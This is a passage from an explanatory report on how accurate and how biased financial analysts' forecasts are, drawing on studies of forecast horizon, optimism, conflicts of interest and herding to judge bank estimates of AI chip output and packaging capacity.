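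Predictable error is error that a reader could have corrected using public data, such as a habit of forecasting too high. Noise is variation in the forecasts that no information explains. The information advantage is what analysts know beyond the model's data, for instance from talking to management or suppliers. Predictable error and noise both grow strongly with horizon. The estimated information advantage was constant across horizons in the paper's 2021 version, but decays rapidly in the published version. If the published result also holds for chips, a check with suppliers that is very informative about next year's packaging lines is of little use for predicting the lines two years later.

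Even so, adding analysts' longer forecasts to the best statistical model slightly reduced its error at two and three years. Bradshaw and colleagues got their best results at those horizons from a naive extrapolation of the analysts' one-year forecast. This extrapolation was more accurate than the analysts' own longer forecasts, so the one-year forecast apparently already contained much of what they knew about the third year.

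### How long fast growth lasts

Compute forecasters usually care less about whether a company's earnings fluctuate than about whether very fast growth will continue. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003) examined this in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, using a sample of US listed companies from 1951 to 1998 that averaged about 2,900 companies a year. Only about a tenth of companies grew faster than 18% a year over ten years.

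They also counted how many companies grew faster than the median company several years in a row. If growth were as random as a coin toss, about 3.1% would do so for five years. The actual share was 3.0% for earnings and 6.3% for sales, about twice what chance would produce. Among a group of technology and pharmaceutical companies, the shares were 4.1% for earnings and 8.5% for sales, though some of the difference from the wider market arises because only companies that survived long enough could be counted.

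Sales growth tends to persist somewhat, but earnings growth hardly persists at all. Among companies whose sales had grown faster than the median in each of the past three years, 22.8% did so again in each of the next three, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance. Past sales growth is therefore useful for forecasting, although most of these companies did not repeat the run.

Analysts expected growth to persist far more than it did. Chan and colleagues sorted companies into five groups by analysts' long-term growth forecasts from 1982 onwards, and growth fell furthest short in the group with the highest forecasts. The median forecast in that group was 22.4% a year, but the median company that survived five years achieved 9.5%. Over five years, earnings would have multiplied by 2.75 at the forecast rate but multiplied by 1.57 at the achieved rate, giving a ratio of outcome to forecast of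 0.57. In the group with the lowest forecasts, growth was 2% against a forecast of 6%, giving a ratio of 0.83. Cusatis and Woolridge (2008), in *The Accuracy of Analysts' Long-Term Earnings Per Share Growth Rate Forecasts*, also found that long-term forecasts were less accurate than one-year forecasts and that both were too high.

Chan and colleagues attribute the lack of persistence to competition, which reduces unusually high profits. Competition is a weaker reason to expect growth in total AI compute to slow than to expect one company's growth to slow. If AMD takes customers from Nvidia, Nvidia grows more slowly, but the chips still get made. A forecast for one designer should therefore allow for lost market share, which largely cancels out in the industry total. A general fall in demand for AI chips would lower that total.

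### Why earnings errors overstate revenue errors

Earnings are what remains after subtracting one large number, costs, from another, revenue. A small percentage error in either can become a very large percentage error in the difference. If *m* is the profit margin, *r* is the percentage error in revenue and *c* is the percentage error in costs, then:

percentage error in earnings = (*r* − (1 − *m*) × *c*) ÷ *m*

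The median company in Bilinski and Eames (2018), *Analyst Revenue Forecast Reporting and the Quality of Revenues and Expenses*, had a net margin of 4.1%. On revenue of $100 million, it would have costs of $95.9 million and earnings of $4.1 million. If an analyst gets the costs right but forecasts revenue of $105 million, the revenue forecast is 5% too high and the earnings forecast, at $9.1 million, is 122% too high. If the analyst instead gets revenue right but costs wrong by 1%, the earnings forecast is off by 23%.

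Errors in revenue and cost forecasts often go in the same direction, which reduces the error in earnings. If both were 5% too high, earnings would be only 5% too high. Most cases will fall between this and the larger error that results when only revenue is too high, because some costs rise with sales and others, such as research staff, don't in the short run.

A revenue error also causes a smaller percentage error in earnings when the net margin is higher. For a chip designer with a net margin of 50%, a 5% error in revenue with no error in costs produces only a 10% error in earnings. Revenue forecasts for a very profitable company are therefore not necessarily many times more accurate than its earnings forecasts.

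The spread of actual growth rates gives a rough idea of the difference across ordinary companies. The table shows the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles in Chan and colleagues' data, with five- and ten-year growth given as annual rates.

| Period | Sales growth | Earnings growth | Earnings range ÷ sales range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −13% to +39% | −38% to +90% | 2.5 |
| 5 years | −4% to +22% | −10% to +30% | 1.6 |
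| 10 years | 0% to +18% | −3% to +20% | 1.3 |

These are outcomes rather than forecast errors, but anyone who had predicted median growth for every company would have made errors with this spread. By this measure, earnings were about two and a half times as hard to predict as sales over one year, but only slightly harder over ten years, presumably because swings in margins matter less once growth has accumulated for a decade. Forecasters should therefore discount earnings evidence less at long horizons, even though earnings forecasts look worst there.

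Bilinski and Eames studied one-year-ahead forecasts for 3,300 companies from 2000 to 2013. Analysts' earnings forecasts were less accurate for companies with erratic expense accounting, but their revenue forecasts were not. Both were less accurate when revenue accounting was erratic. Bilinski's *The analyst decision to issue revenue forecasts* also found that poor financial reporting harms revenue forecasts less than earnings forecasts.

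The record for revenue forecasts is shorter, however. In the Bilinski and Eames sample, the share of earnings forecasts that came with a revenue forecast in I/B/E/S rose from 7.4% in 2000 to 74.3% in 2013. The average accuracy of these revenue forecasts also probably makes revenue look easier to predict than it is, because analysts were less likely to submit a revenue forecast when a company's revenue accounting was erratic, which is when the forecast would have been least accurate. Semiconductor revenue can be hard to predict, as Gartner's large mid-year revision for 2026 showed.

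Revenue forecasts leave out the uncertainty in costs, but converting revenue into units brings some uncertainty back because the average selling price is also uncertain. With independent errors of 10% in revenue and 15% in the average selling price, the number of chips is uncertain by about 18%. Capacity forecasts don't depend on costs or prices. Profit margins don't amplify their errors, so there is no reason to expect those errors to be as large as errors in earnings forecasts, though their size can't be estimated from the earnings studies.

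### Chip forecasts at one quarter, one year and three years

Short-range forecasts are generally the most accurate, and this should also hold for AI chips, because many of the chips that will ship next quarter are already being made. Epoch AI estimates that chips ship about eight weeks after packaging starts, which would mean that the chips shipping in the first eight weeks of a quarter have already entered packaging when it begins. An analyst with good contacts can learn a lot about those chips.

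The steep improvement in annual earnings forecasts shortly before the announcement shouldn't carry over to chip forecasts. By then, the company has usually reported three of the year's four quarters. When Bradshaw and colleagues let the no-change forecast use the latest four quarters too, the analysts' largest lead over it fell from 2.82% of the share price to 0.62%, so most of that lead had come from having newer accounts. Chip forecasters rarely get such updates. If Google doesn't disclose its TPU shipments, a mistake about the first quarter can still be in the estimate at the end of the year. The 10% bias in earnings forecasts a month ahead is therefore a poor guide to the error in a count of chips.

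Analysts forecast more accurately than a simple rule when looking one year ahead. Their advantage may be larger for packaging capacity than for earnings, because next year's expansion is easier to predict from machine orders than next year's profit is from a company's accounts. A compute forecaster should usually give a well-sourced capacity estimate for next year more weight than a trend line.

But the forecaster should not cut that estimate to correct for the 60% bias that Guedj and Bouchaud found. That figure is an average over thousands of companies, many with thin margins, and the bias nearly vanished in some years. Forecasts for AI companies may not be too high at all, since forecasts of Nvidia's revenue in the AI boom were too low.

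For a forecast three years ahead, most of the orders that analysts could check do not exist yet. The earnings evidence suggests extending the bank's one-year forecast with a simple rule, then checking whether the bank's own three-year figure differs for a stated reason, such as a factory already under construction. Assuming no change is the wrong rule here because the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. That rule does well for earnings because a typical company's profits grow slowly compared with how much they fluctuate. A constant growth rate is a fairer benchmark for the bank's forecast, although the growth-rate studies are a reason not to assume that an exceptional rate will last.

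Errors in chip forecasts may also keep growing at horizons where errors in earnings forecasts level off. In the de Silva and Thesmar data, the analysts' typical error nearly doubled between one and two years, to 61%, but rose only to 65% at three years. A mistaken growth rate, by contrast, compounds. If a forecaster expects CoWoS capacity to grow by 80% a year, in line with TSMC's guidance, and it actually grows by 60%, capacity will be 11% below the forecast after one year and 30% below after three. If it grows by 100%, capacity will be 11% above the forecast after one year and 37% above after three. If the yearly misses of 11% were instead independent, they would partly cancel out, and the typical error after three years would be only about 19%.

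## Why analysts' forecasts lean optimistic

The earnings forecasts in the long-horizon studies were usually too high. Whether forecasts of chips and wafers also tend to be too high depends on what causes the optimism. Researchers have blamed banks' pursuit of underwriting fees, analysts' career incentives, analysts' need for access to company managers, their freedom to stop covering companies they view unfavorably, and honest mistakes.

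A list of a bank's clients is enough to show that it has a conflict of interest, but not that its forecasts are biased. Showing bias requires comparing the forecasts with what happened, or with those of analysts who had no such conflict.

### Investment-banking business

A bank that underwrites a share offering sells the shares to investors for a fee, and companies care what the bank's analyst will say about them afterwards. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) cites surveys in which about 75% of executives taking their companies public said that the quality of a bank's research department and its analyst's reputation were key factors in choosing an underwriter. Analysts who helped to win deals could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of colleagues who didn't. The paper also quotes an internal Morgan Stanley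 memo, reported in 1992: "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, tested whether this pressure affected what analysts published. They started from 2,400 offerings by listed US companies between 1989 and 1994. Where possible, they paired a forecast or rating from the lead underwriter's analyst with one for the same company from an analyst at an unconnected bank. The table shows the averages before the offerings.

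| | Lead underwriter's analyst | Unconnected analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Current year's earnings, as a share of the share price | 7.04% | 7.09% |
| Next year's earnings, as a share of the share price | 9.88% | 9.80% |
| Five-year earnings growth, per year | 21.3% | 20.7% |
| Rating, from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell) | 1.74 | 2.10 |

The underwriters' analysts gave much more favourable ratings. Only 0.7% of their ratings were some form of "sell", compared with 5.8% for other analysts. But the two groups' earnings forecasts were almost identical. The underwriters' growth forecasts were 0.56 percentage points a year higher, which compounds to earnings about 2.3% higher after five years. Lin and McNichols point out that the groups differed most on the items that are hardest to check against an outcome.

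Dechow and colleagues had earlier found a gap of 4 points in growth forecasts. Lin and McNichols suspect the gap arose because that comparison did not match analysts by company, and underwriters' analysts may cover more small, fast-growing companies.

A favourable rating from an underwriter's analyst can be sincere, because a company may choose the bank whose analyst already likes it. Lin and McNichols tested this explanation and found that share prices reacted worse to a "hold" rating from a lead underwriter's analyst than to one from an unconnected analyst, apparently because investors suspected that the underwriter's analyst meant "sell". They found no such difference for "buy" ratings. If companies were just choosing more optimistic analysts, investors should have discounted the "buy" ratings as well.

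Michaely and Womack studied 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. In the year after a "buy" rating from the lead underwriter, the shares did 5.3% worse than those of similar-sized companies, compared with 13.1% better after a "buy" from another bank's analyst. For 12 of the 14 main underwriters, the shares the bank recommended did worse when it had handled the offering itself, so weaker analysts at some banks don't fully explain the gap. Lin and McNichols found no comparable gap for companies that were already listed, perhaps because investors know more about them than about companies new to the market.

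Michaely and Womack then asked 26 finance professionals whether the underwriters' ratings reflected strategy or sincere enthusiasm. Twenty-three chose strategy, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. These are only opinions, and press stories may have influenced them, but the bankers at least had a reason to say the enthusiasm was sincere.

The conflict of interest may affect ratings more than forecasts because the two have different readers. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) used data from 1993 to 2002 and found that small investors followed ratings, while large investors discounted the ratings and followed the earnings forecasts. Underwriters' analysts rated a company above the consensus 69% of the time, compared with 54% for other analysts, yet their earnings forecasts were lower on average than other analysts'. Among underwriters' analysts,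 those with the most favourable ratings tended to have the lowest forecasts. If they had sincerely overestimated a company, both their rating and their forecast would have been too high.

There is good evidence that underwriting distorts banks' stock ratings, but little that it raises their earnings forecasts for the next year or two. This is fairly good news for compute forecasters, who use banks' numerical forecasts and can ignore their ratings.

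### Careers

Brokers also have a reason to reward optimism about companies that are not banking clients. Any investor can act on a recommendation to buy, but few will sell shares they don't own, so optimistic research generates more trading and commissions.

In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) tested whether optimism helped analysts' careers, using the forecasts of 12,336 analysts at 619 brokers between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on pay, so they tracked moves between ordinary brokers and the ten or so most prestigious ones, where analysts usually earned much more. They scored each analyst's past forecasts for accuracy and for how often they exceeded the consensus.

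Both accuracy and optimism helped analysts' careers. The most accurate tenth of analysts were 52% more likely than others to move up to a prestigious broker, and the least accurate tenth were 62% more likely to move down from one. Among equally accurate analysts, the most optimistic tenth were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Only about 2.7% of experienced analysts at ordinary brokers moved up each year, so a 90% increase would raise the chance to roughly 5%.

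Hong and Kubik found that accuracy mattered less to analysts' careers during the stock market boom of 1996 to 2000, and found weaker evidence that optimism mattered more. The pattern was similar among analysts who covered companies their own employer had underwritten.

The study measured optimism relative to the consensus, so it can't show whether the consensus itself was too high. Hong and Kubik infer that brokers valued analysts who helped to promote shares. This is plausible, but job moves alone can't prove it, because prestigious brokers may have been hiring for something that tends to go with optimism, such as a talent for persuading clients.

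### Access to management and the walk-down

Analysts get important information from managers, who can punish an unwelcome report by not returning calls. Ke and Yu (2006) studied how biased forecasts affected analysts' accuracy and their risk of being fired. They concluded that analysts use biased forecasts to win favour with managers and get better access to private information. The results held whether or not the analyst's employer had an investment-banking business, so separating research from banking would not remove this incentive.

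The forecasts that please managers change over the year. Early in the year, managers want a high forecast because it supports the share price. Just before the results, they prefer one slightly below what they are about to report, because investors reward companies that beat expectations. Forecasts therefore tend to start too high and fall until the company can beat them, a pattern known as the walk-down.

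Suppose analysts forecast in January that a company will earn $2.16 a share. They cut the forecast over the year and reach $1.99 just before the company reports $2.00, which beats the consensus by a cent. The ratio of outcome to forecast is 1.005 for the final forecast and 0.93 for the January forecast.

In *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004) examined US earnings forecasts from 1984 to 2001. In every period, the median forecast started the year too high and came down as the results approached. In the 1980s it stayed at or above the reported figure. By 1992–94 it dropped below that figure two months before the announcement, and from 1995 onwards three months before. The final median error was only one cent a share.

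Richardson and colleagues link the change to managers' growing interest in the share price immediately after an earnings announcement. Companies were paying managers more in share options, and most came to ban insiders from trading in the weeks before an announcement. In 1991 regulators also made it easier for managers to sell shares as soon as they had exercised their options.

If managers guide forecasts down to help their own share sales, final forecasts should be too low more often before those sales. They were too low 66% of the time when insiders were net sellers after the results, and 54% of the time when they were not. But managers might also sell after good news that surprised everyone, which would produce the same link. Richardson and colleagues therefore tested for the full walk-down, in which forecasts start the quarter too high and end it too low. This was also more common before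 insider sales, at 27% compared with 21%. The six-point difference is modest, and the researchers could not observe what managers told analysts.

Many forecasts don't follow the walk-down, in which they start too high and end too low. Teoh, Chang and Zhang (2009) separate it from cases where forecasts stay too low all quarter, stay too high, or start too low and end too high. A company can therefore beat the final forecast whether the early forecasts were too high or too low.

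If Nvidia beats the consensus for a quarter by 2%, this shows only that the last forecast before the results was too low, which managers and analysts may both have wanted. The beat alone is not a reason to raise banks' forecasts for 2028, although longer-range forecasts were often too low during the AI boom as well.

### Dropping companies they dislike

The consensus can be too high even when every analyst is honest. Suppose five analysts study a company that will earn $100 million, and their sincere estimates are $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million. The average is right. If the two most pessimistic analysts decide the company isn't worth covering, the remaining three estimates average $110 million, and the published consensus is 10% too high.

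McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, found that analysts tended to start covering a company when their information about it was favourable and to stop when it was unfavourable. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997), they studied 523 analysts covering 3,774 companies. Companies that analysts had just added earned higher returns on shareholders' equity than companies they already covered, while those they dropped earned lower returns.

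Analysts were also slower to report bad news about the companies they continued to cover. The median gap was 98 days between upgrades and 127 days between downgrades. McNichols suggested that some analysts wait to see whether the next news is better, or let someone else publish the bad news first.

Selection explains little of Lin and McNichols' results, because they compared analysts who covered the same company. To check whether underwriters' analysts avoided weaker companies, they also compared unconnected analysts' ratings of companies that the underwriters' analysts did and did not cover. The ratings were about the same for both groups.

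Selection is probably a small problem for the largest AI companies, because a bank with a technology team can hardly stop covering Nvidia or Microsoft when its analyst becomes pessimistic. The problem could be larger for small companies that rent out AI chips, since a bank can ignore them without anyone noticing. A forecaster who adds up banks' estimates for these companies should check whether some banks have stopped covering them.

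### Honest error

Some optimism is probably just poor judgement. Chan and colleagues found that analysts expected fast-growing companies to keep up their growth far longer than the companies did, which is consistent with extrapolating from recent success.

Michaely and Womack discuss two other mistakes that could explain why underwriters' analysts recommended poor shares. One is the "inside view", which means judging a company by its own story and ignoring how similar companies have fared. The other is anchoring, which means keeping to an earlier estimate despite new evidence. An analyst who helped to sell shares at $18 may sincerely think they are a bargain at $14. Michaely and Womack thought deliberate distortion was the more important cause, but acknowledged that they could not settle the question with their data.

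Malmendier and Shanthikumar found some evidence that optimism is honest among analysts without an underwriting tie. Among these analysts, those who gave more favourable ratings also tended to make higher earnings forecasts, as one would expect if they believed what they wrote.

Honest error is the cause most likely to affect firms without a bank, such as Gartner and SemiAnalysis. It can also make forecasts too low, because an analyst who extrapolates last year's growth will forecast too much when growth slows and too little when it speeds up. The low forecasts of Nvidia's revenue during the AI boom could have come from the same habit that produces high forecasts for companies past their peak.

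### The research rules and the change in 2025

US regulators have mainly tried to control the conflict of interest between research and investment banking. In 2003 ten large brokers agreed to a $1.4 billion settlement over allegations that banking interests had compromised their research, and two more firms settled in 2004. According to Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), the settlement required barriers between research and banking staff, funding for independent research, and standard disclosures. A chaperone had to be present whenever the two groups communicated.

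That settlement is now largely over. On 5 December 2025, the SEC agreed to end the remaining requirements (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and a federal court later approved the change. The banks had asked for it, arguing that the restrictions were no longer necessary (Ropes & Gray, *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks*, 2025).

Rule 2241, a 2015 rule from FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokers, still bars investment bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay. Brokers can't base an analyst's pay on contributions to banking business, and analysts can't solicit that business. Research reports must disclose conflicts of interest. The rule also requires barriers between the research and investment banking departments, but it doesn't require a chaperone when they communicate.

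Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected to the loss of the chaperones and warned that research could become tainted again. Robert Cook, who runs FINRA and was defending its rule, replied in *Time to Move On* that Rule 2241 covers more than 250 firms that the settlement never reached. He also noted that FINRA had punished several of the settlement banks for analysts improperly soliciting work on a 2014 share offering, so the chaperones had not prevented it. Rule 2241's predecessors did not prevent it either, and the case shows that the pressure on analysts outlasted the reforms. FINRA was consulting its members on its research rules when Cook wrote, so Rule 2241 could change too.

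The studies of underwriting and careers above all used data from 2002 or earlier, before the settlement took effect. Underwriting ties may distort ratings less now. The rules offer less protection against the other causes, since an analyst at a broker with no investment banking business can still want access to managers, stop covering a disappointing company or extrapolate too far.

### Banks, AI companies and chip estimates

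The banks that publish chip estimates also want AI companies' business. Morgan Stanley, JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs led the March 2025 IPO of CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, and analysts at all three banks began covering the company the following month. Morgan Stanley and JP Morgan also produce the CoWoS wafer estimates that compute forecasters use.

A bank can have a conflict of interest over a company it only hopes to win as a client. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, considered pressure from such companies, and counted services such as merger advice as well as underwriting. By that standard, most large banks probably have a conflict of interest over most large AI companies.

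No published study appears to have tested whether banking ties affect analysts' estimates of chips shipped or wafers packaged, so these findings don't show that chip estimates are biased. The research on earnings gives reasons both to trust and to doubt them. Chip estimates go mainly to professional investors, who can compare them with other banks' figures and sometimes with their own contacts. Malmendier and Shanthikumar's results suggest that analysts have little to gain from misleading such readers. But Lin and McNichols found the largest differences in the items that were hardest to check, and the number of wafers TSMC packaged for one customer is very hard to check.

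Companies report their revenue, so analysts have some incentive to forecast it accurately, but this does not fully constrain their chip counts. Suppose an analyst forecasts $150 billion of revenue from 5 million chips at $30,000 each. Raising the count to 5.5 million and cutting the price to about $27,300 would leave the revenue forecast unchanged. Readers could not detect the extra 10% from the company's results, so it would not hurt the analyst's reputation.

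An analyst might also overestimate one chip designer's share of output without changing the industry total. When packaging is scarce, giving one designer more wafers leaves fewer for another, so a bank hoping for work from the first could be wrong about both companies while its estimate of industry output remained sound. This bias matters less for forecasting total compute than for comparing Nvidia with AMD, although the compute total would still be somewhat off because their chips differ in computing power.

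The pressure to lower forecasts just before results is probably weaker for chip counts than for earnings, because most chip companies don't report a count and so have no forecast to beat. But that pressure may make revenue forecasts from the last weeks before results slightly low, and chip counts calculated from them would then be low too.

Lin and McNichols' method would work for chips too. A researcher could take estimates of the same product for the same year, published at about the same time, and compare those from banks that had worked for the chip designer with those from banks that had not. Even without the true number of chips, the comparison would show whether banks with ties to the designer published higher figures, though not whether either group was right.

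Until someone does this, forecasters have no good basis for lowering a bank's chip estimate because of who its clients are. If the effect were as small as the one on growth forecasts, about 2% after five years, the uncertainty in prices and packaging yields would be much larger. As a rough check, a forecaster can compare the bank's figure with one from a specialist firm that does no underwriting, such as SemiAnalysis. However, SemiAnalysis sells its data to chip suppliers and hyperscalers, so it also has an incentive to please its customers.

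## Why agreement among banks is weak evidence

Banks' forecasts often nearly agree, but for company earnings, close agreement has been a poor guide to accuracy. Guedj and Bouchaud found that the error in the consensus forecast was 3 to 10 times the dispersion among the individual analysts' forecasts. They concluded that the analysts were copying one another, though the same pattern can arise without copying.

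### Shared surprises

Guedj and Bouchaud considered a more innocent explanation, that competent analysts agree because they all use the same information. They rejected it because the forecast errors were so large. They argued that errors of that size meant the information was ambiguous, and that honest analysts should then disagree with each other by about as much as they are wrong. In their view, the narrow spread "can only be explained by a copy-cat mechanism".

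This overlooks the possibility that every analyst lacks the same piece of information. Each analyst's error has two parts:

error = common part + private part

Dispersion depends only on the private part of each analyst's error, which differs from one analyst to the next. The common part moves every forecast by the same amount, so it doesn't affect dispersion. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, use a similar breakdown for exchange-rate forecasts, where subtracting the consensus from each forecast removes the common component.

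Analysts can share a large error even when they work independently. Suppose ten of them expect a chip designer to ship about 5.0 million chips, and their individual errors are typically 0.1 million. If a new export rule then blocks the sale of 0.5 million chips, the consensus will be too high by about 0.5 million, five times the spread among their forecasts.

If *C* and *P* are the standard deviations of the common and private parts, and the private parts of *n* analysts are independent, then:

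typical consensus error ÷ dispersion = √(*C*² ÷ *P*² + 1 ÷ *n*)

With ten analysts and no common part, this ratio is only 0.32, because the private errors mostly cancel in the average. The ratio reaches 3 when the common part, *C*, is about three times the private part, *P*, and 10 when it is about ten times. The correlation between two analysts' errors, *r*, equals *C*² ÷ (*C*² + *P*²), so ratios of 3 and 10 correspond to correlations of about 0.90 and 0.99. Either copying or an unforeseen recession could produce correlations that high.

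The ratio of error to dispersion is also uncertain. Guedj and Bouchaud measure error by a root mean square, which a few very large misses can dominate, but describe their dispersion as an average. Elsewhere in the paper, they give ratios of about 7 for EU companies, 10 for large US companies and 40 for their whole US sample.

Dispersion still gives some indication of how large the error will be. Among large US companies, Guedj and Bouchaud found a correlation of 0.46 between dispersion and the size of the error, so differences in dispersion account for about a fifth of the variation in error. Wide disagreement is a useful warning. But the line they fitted predicts some error even when analysts agree perfectly, so close agreement offers less reassurance.

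### Whether analysts copy one another

An analyst can benefit from copying others even when it makes the forecast worse. *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (Trueman, 1994) presents a theoretical model in which analysts tend to publish forecasts closer to earlier expectations than their information justifies. They also herd, moving towards forecasts that other analysts have already announced. They do this to look more skilled than they are, and weaker analysts herd more.

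Other theories predict the opposite. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2009) contrasts Trueman's model with one by Prendergast and Stole, in which junior managers exaggerate their private information to seem talented and become more cautious once they have a reputation to protect.

Some of the evidence for herding comes from analysts' careers. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over bold forecasts, meaning forecasts far from the consensus, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, which would fit a fear of dismissal but could also be because they had less information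 of their own.

*Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) classifies each forecast as bold if it is above both the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, and as herding otherwise. If an analyst's last forecast was 5.0 million chips and the consensus is 5.4 million, a new forecast of 5.6 million is bold and one of 5.2 million is herding.

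Bold forecasts were more accurate, and they came more often from analysts who were experienced, had good records or worked at large brokers. Revisions classed as herding were also more closely related to the remaining error, which suggests that analysts had left out some of what they knew. But Clement and Tse's classification can't distinguish copying from learning. If an analyst hears from a supplier that the right number is 5.2 million, the analyst will publish 5.2 million, and the method will label that forecast herding.

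Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. An honest forecast should be too high about as often as it is too low, whether it is above or below the consensus. An analyst who herds pulls a high forecast down towards the consensus, so it ends up above the outcome less than half the time. In the same way, a low forecast ends up below the outcome less than half the time. An analyst who exaggerates produces the reverse. The test statistic, *S*, is the average of two shares:

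*S* = ½ × (share of above-consensus forecasts that exceed the outcome + share of below-consensus forecasts that fall short of it)

A shared surprise changes the two shares in opposite directions and drops out of the average, as these invented numbers illustrate.

| Case | Above consensus, and too high | Below consensus, and too low | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasts, no surprise | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
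| Honest forecasts, bad surprise for everyone | 70% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Herding | 40% | 40% | 0.4 |
| Exaggeration | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |

Bernhardt and colleagues found that US analysts, instead of herding, published forecasts that went too far from the consensus in the direction of their private information. Naujoks and colleagues ran the same test on German earnings forecasts from 1994 to 2005, and about 60% of the forecasts overshot in this way. Analysts overshot more when more of them followed a company. They overshot even for companies on the Neuer Markt, the German exchange for young growth companies, during the technology bubble, when popular opinion held that analysts had followed the crowd.

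Naujoks and colleagues note that the test can give the wrong result if companies adjust their reported earnings in response to forecasts, which is a real concern given how much managers like to beat the consensus. Analysts who stay close to last year's result can also look like herders.

Estimates of herding in exchange-rate forecasts vary widely with the test used. Allayioti and Garratt studied forecasts for nine currencies between 1995 and 2024, mostly from people at investment banks. In one test, they checked whether forecasters who start above the consensus later revise downwards. This test pointed to herding in 86% of cases when they used the current consensus, but in only 44% when they used an older one that forecasters would certainly have seen. Forecasters who correct an earlier mistake also tend to move back towards the consensus, so the test can indicate herding where there is none.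 Their test based on forecast errors, which is closer to Bernhardt and colleagues' method, found herding in about 18% of cases, exaggeration in about 31% and neither in 51%.

Researchers still disagree about whether analysts herd or exaggerate their differences. *Do financial analysts herd?* starts from a model in which, as more forecasters join, forecasts move closer together if analysts want to resemble one another and further apart if they want to stand out. Using I/B/E/S data and a natural experiment, it finds strong evidence of an incentive to herd. This is hard to square with the German finding that competition increased exaggeration.

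On balance, the tests that allow for shared surprises suggest that copying isn't the main reason earnings forecasts agree. That doesn't make their agreement more reassuring. If analysts exaggerate their differences, their honest opinions are even closer together than their published forecasts, so their common error is even larger relative to their real differences of opinion than Guedj and Bouchaud's ratio implies.

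### How many forecasts ten banks are worth

For a compute forecaster, the correlation between banks' errors matters more than its cause. Suppose each of *n* forecasts has an error with variance *s*², and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. The variance of their average adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, then divides by *n*²:

variance of the average = (*n* × *s*² + *n*(*n* − 1) × *r* × *s*²) ÷ *n*² = *s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

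The average of *m* independent forecasts would have a variance of *s*² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasts:

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation of errors | 3 banks | 10 banks | 30 banks | No limit on banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

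If the correlation between banks' errors is 0.9, ten banks' forecasts provide about as much information as 1.1 independent forecasts. If one bank's typical error is 20%, the average of ten has a typical error of 19%, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. Adding ninety more banks would leave the average's typical error at about 19%. Adding one estimate that is only as accurate as a single bank's, but has unrelated errors, would reduce it to about 14% if the forecaster gave that estimate the same weight as the ten banks together.

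The formula assumes that the forecasts are equally accurate and have no bias. If every bank's forecasts are habitually 10% too low, averaging more of them won't reduce that bias.

The closeness of today's forecasts isn't enough to estimate *r* either. That requires a record of past errors, which most chip estimates lack, unlike earnings forecasts. Based on the earnings evidence, 0.9 is a reasonable starting assumption for banks that cover the same company using the same sources. It is probably too high when forecasters work from different evidence, as SemiAnalysis and Bernstein may have done when they disagreed widely about Huawei's chips.

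Errors can also be correlated across companies. Guedj and Bouchaud examined forecasts for 324 large US companies between 1990 and 2003 and found that errors tended to occur together within certain sectors, such as finance and communications. Technology was not among the sectors where they reported the largest correlated errors. But AI chip designers depend on the same packaging lines and memory makers, so a forecaster who adds up estimates for Nvidia, AMD and Google can't count on the errors cancelling out.

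When forecasters copy each other, their average forecast can become less accurate even as their individual forecasts improve. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* analysed 1,317 quarterly earnings announcements from 471 companies, each with at least ten forecasts from users of an online platform. Users who looked at earlier forecasts gave less weight to their own information. This made their individual forecasts more accurate but the consensus less accurate, probably because the consensus left out some of what they knew.

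In *Balancing Act*, Peyravan, Rountree and Sivaramakrishnan studied analysts' forecasts after a company took out a syndicated loan, which may give analysts linked to its lenders better access to private information. Other analysts became more likely to move their forecasts towards those of the linked analysts. These other analysts' forecasts became more accurate, but share prices reacted less to them, which is consistent with the forecasts containing less new information. A bank's forecast that follows a well-informed rival's may therefore be useful on its own, but it adds little for someone who has already read the rival's.

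### Why a plain average underweights private information

Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001) proved in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast* that a plain average of analysts' forecasts gives too much weight to the information they share and too little to what each knows privately.

Suppose public information points to shipments of 5.0 million chips. Ten analysts also make their own inquiries, which have independent errors and point to 6.0 million on average. Each inquiry is as reliable as the public information, so each analyst sensibly gives the two equal weight, and the mean forecast is 5.5 million. But the ten inquiries together should get ten times the weight of the public information, so the best estimate is (5.0 + 10 × 6.0) ÷ 11, or about 5.9 million. The mean forecast is too low because it still gives the public information half the weight, even though the errors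 in the ten inquiries largely cancel out when averaged.

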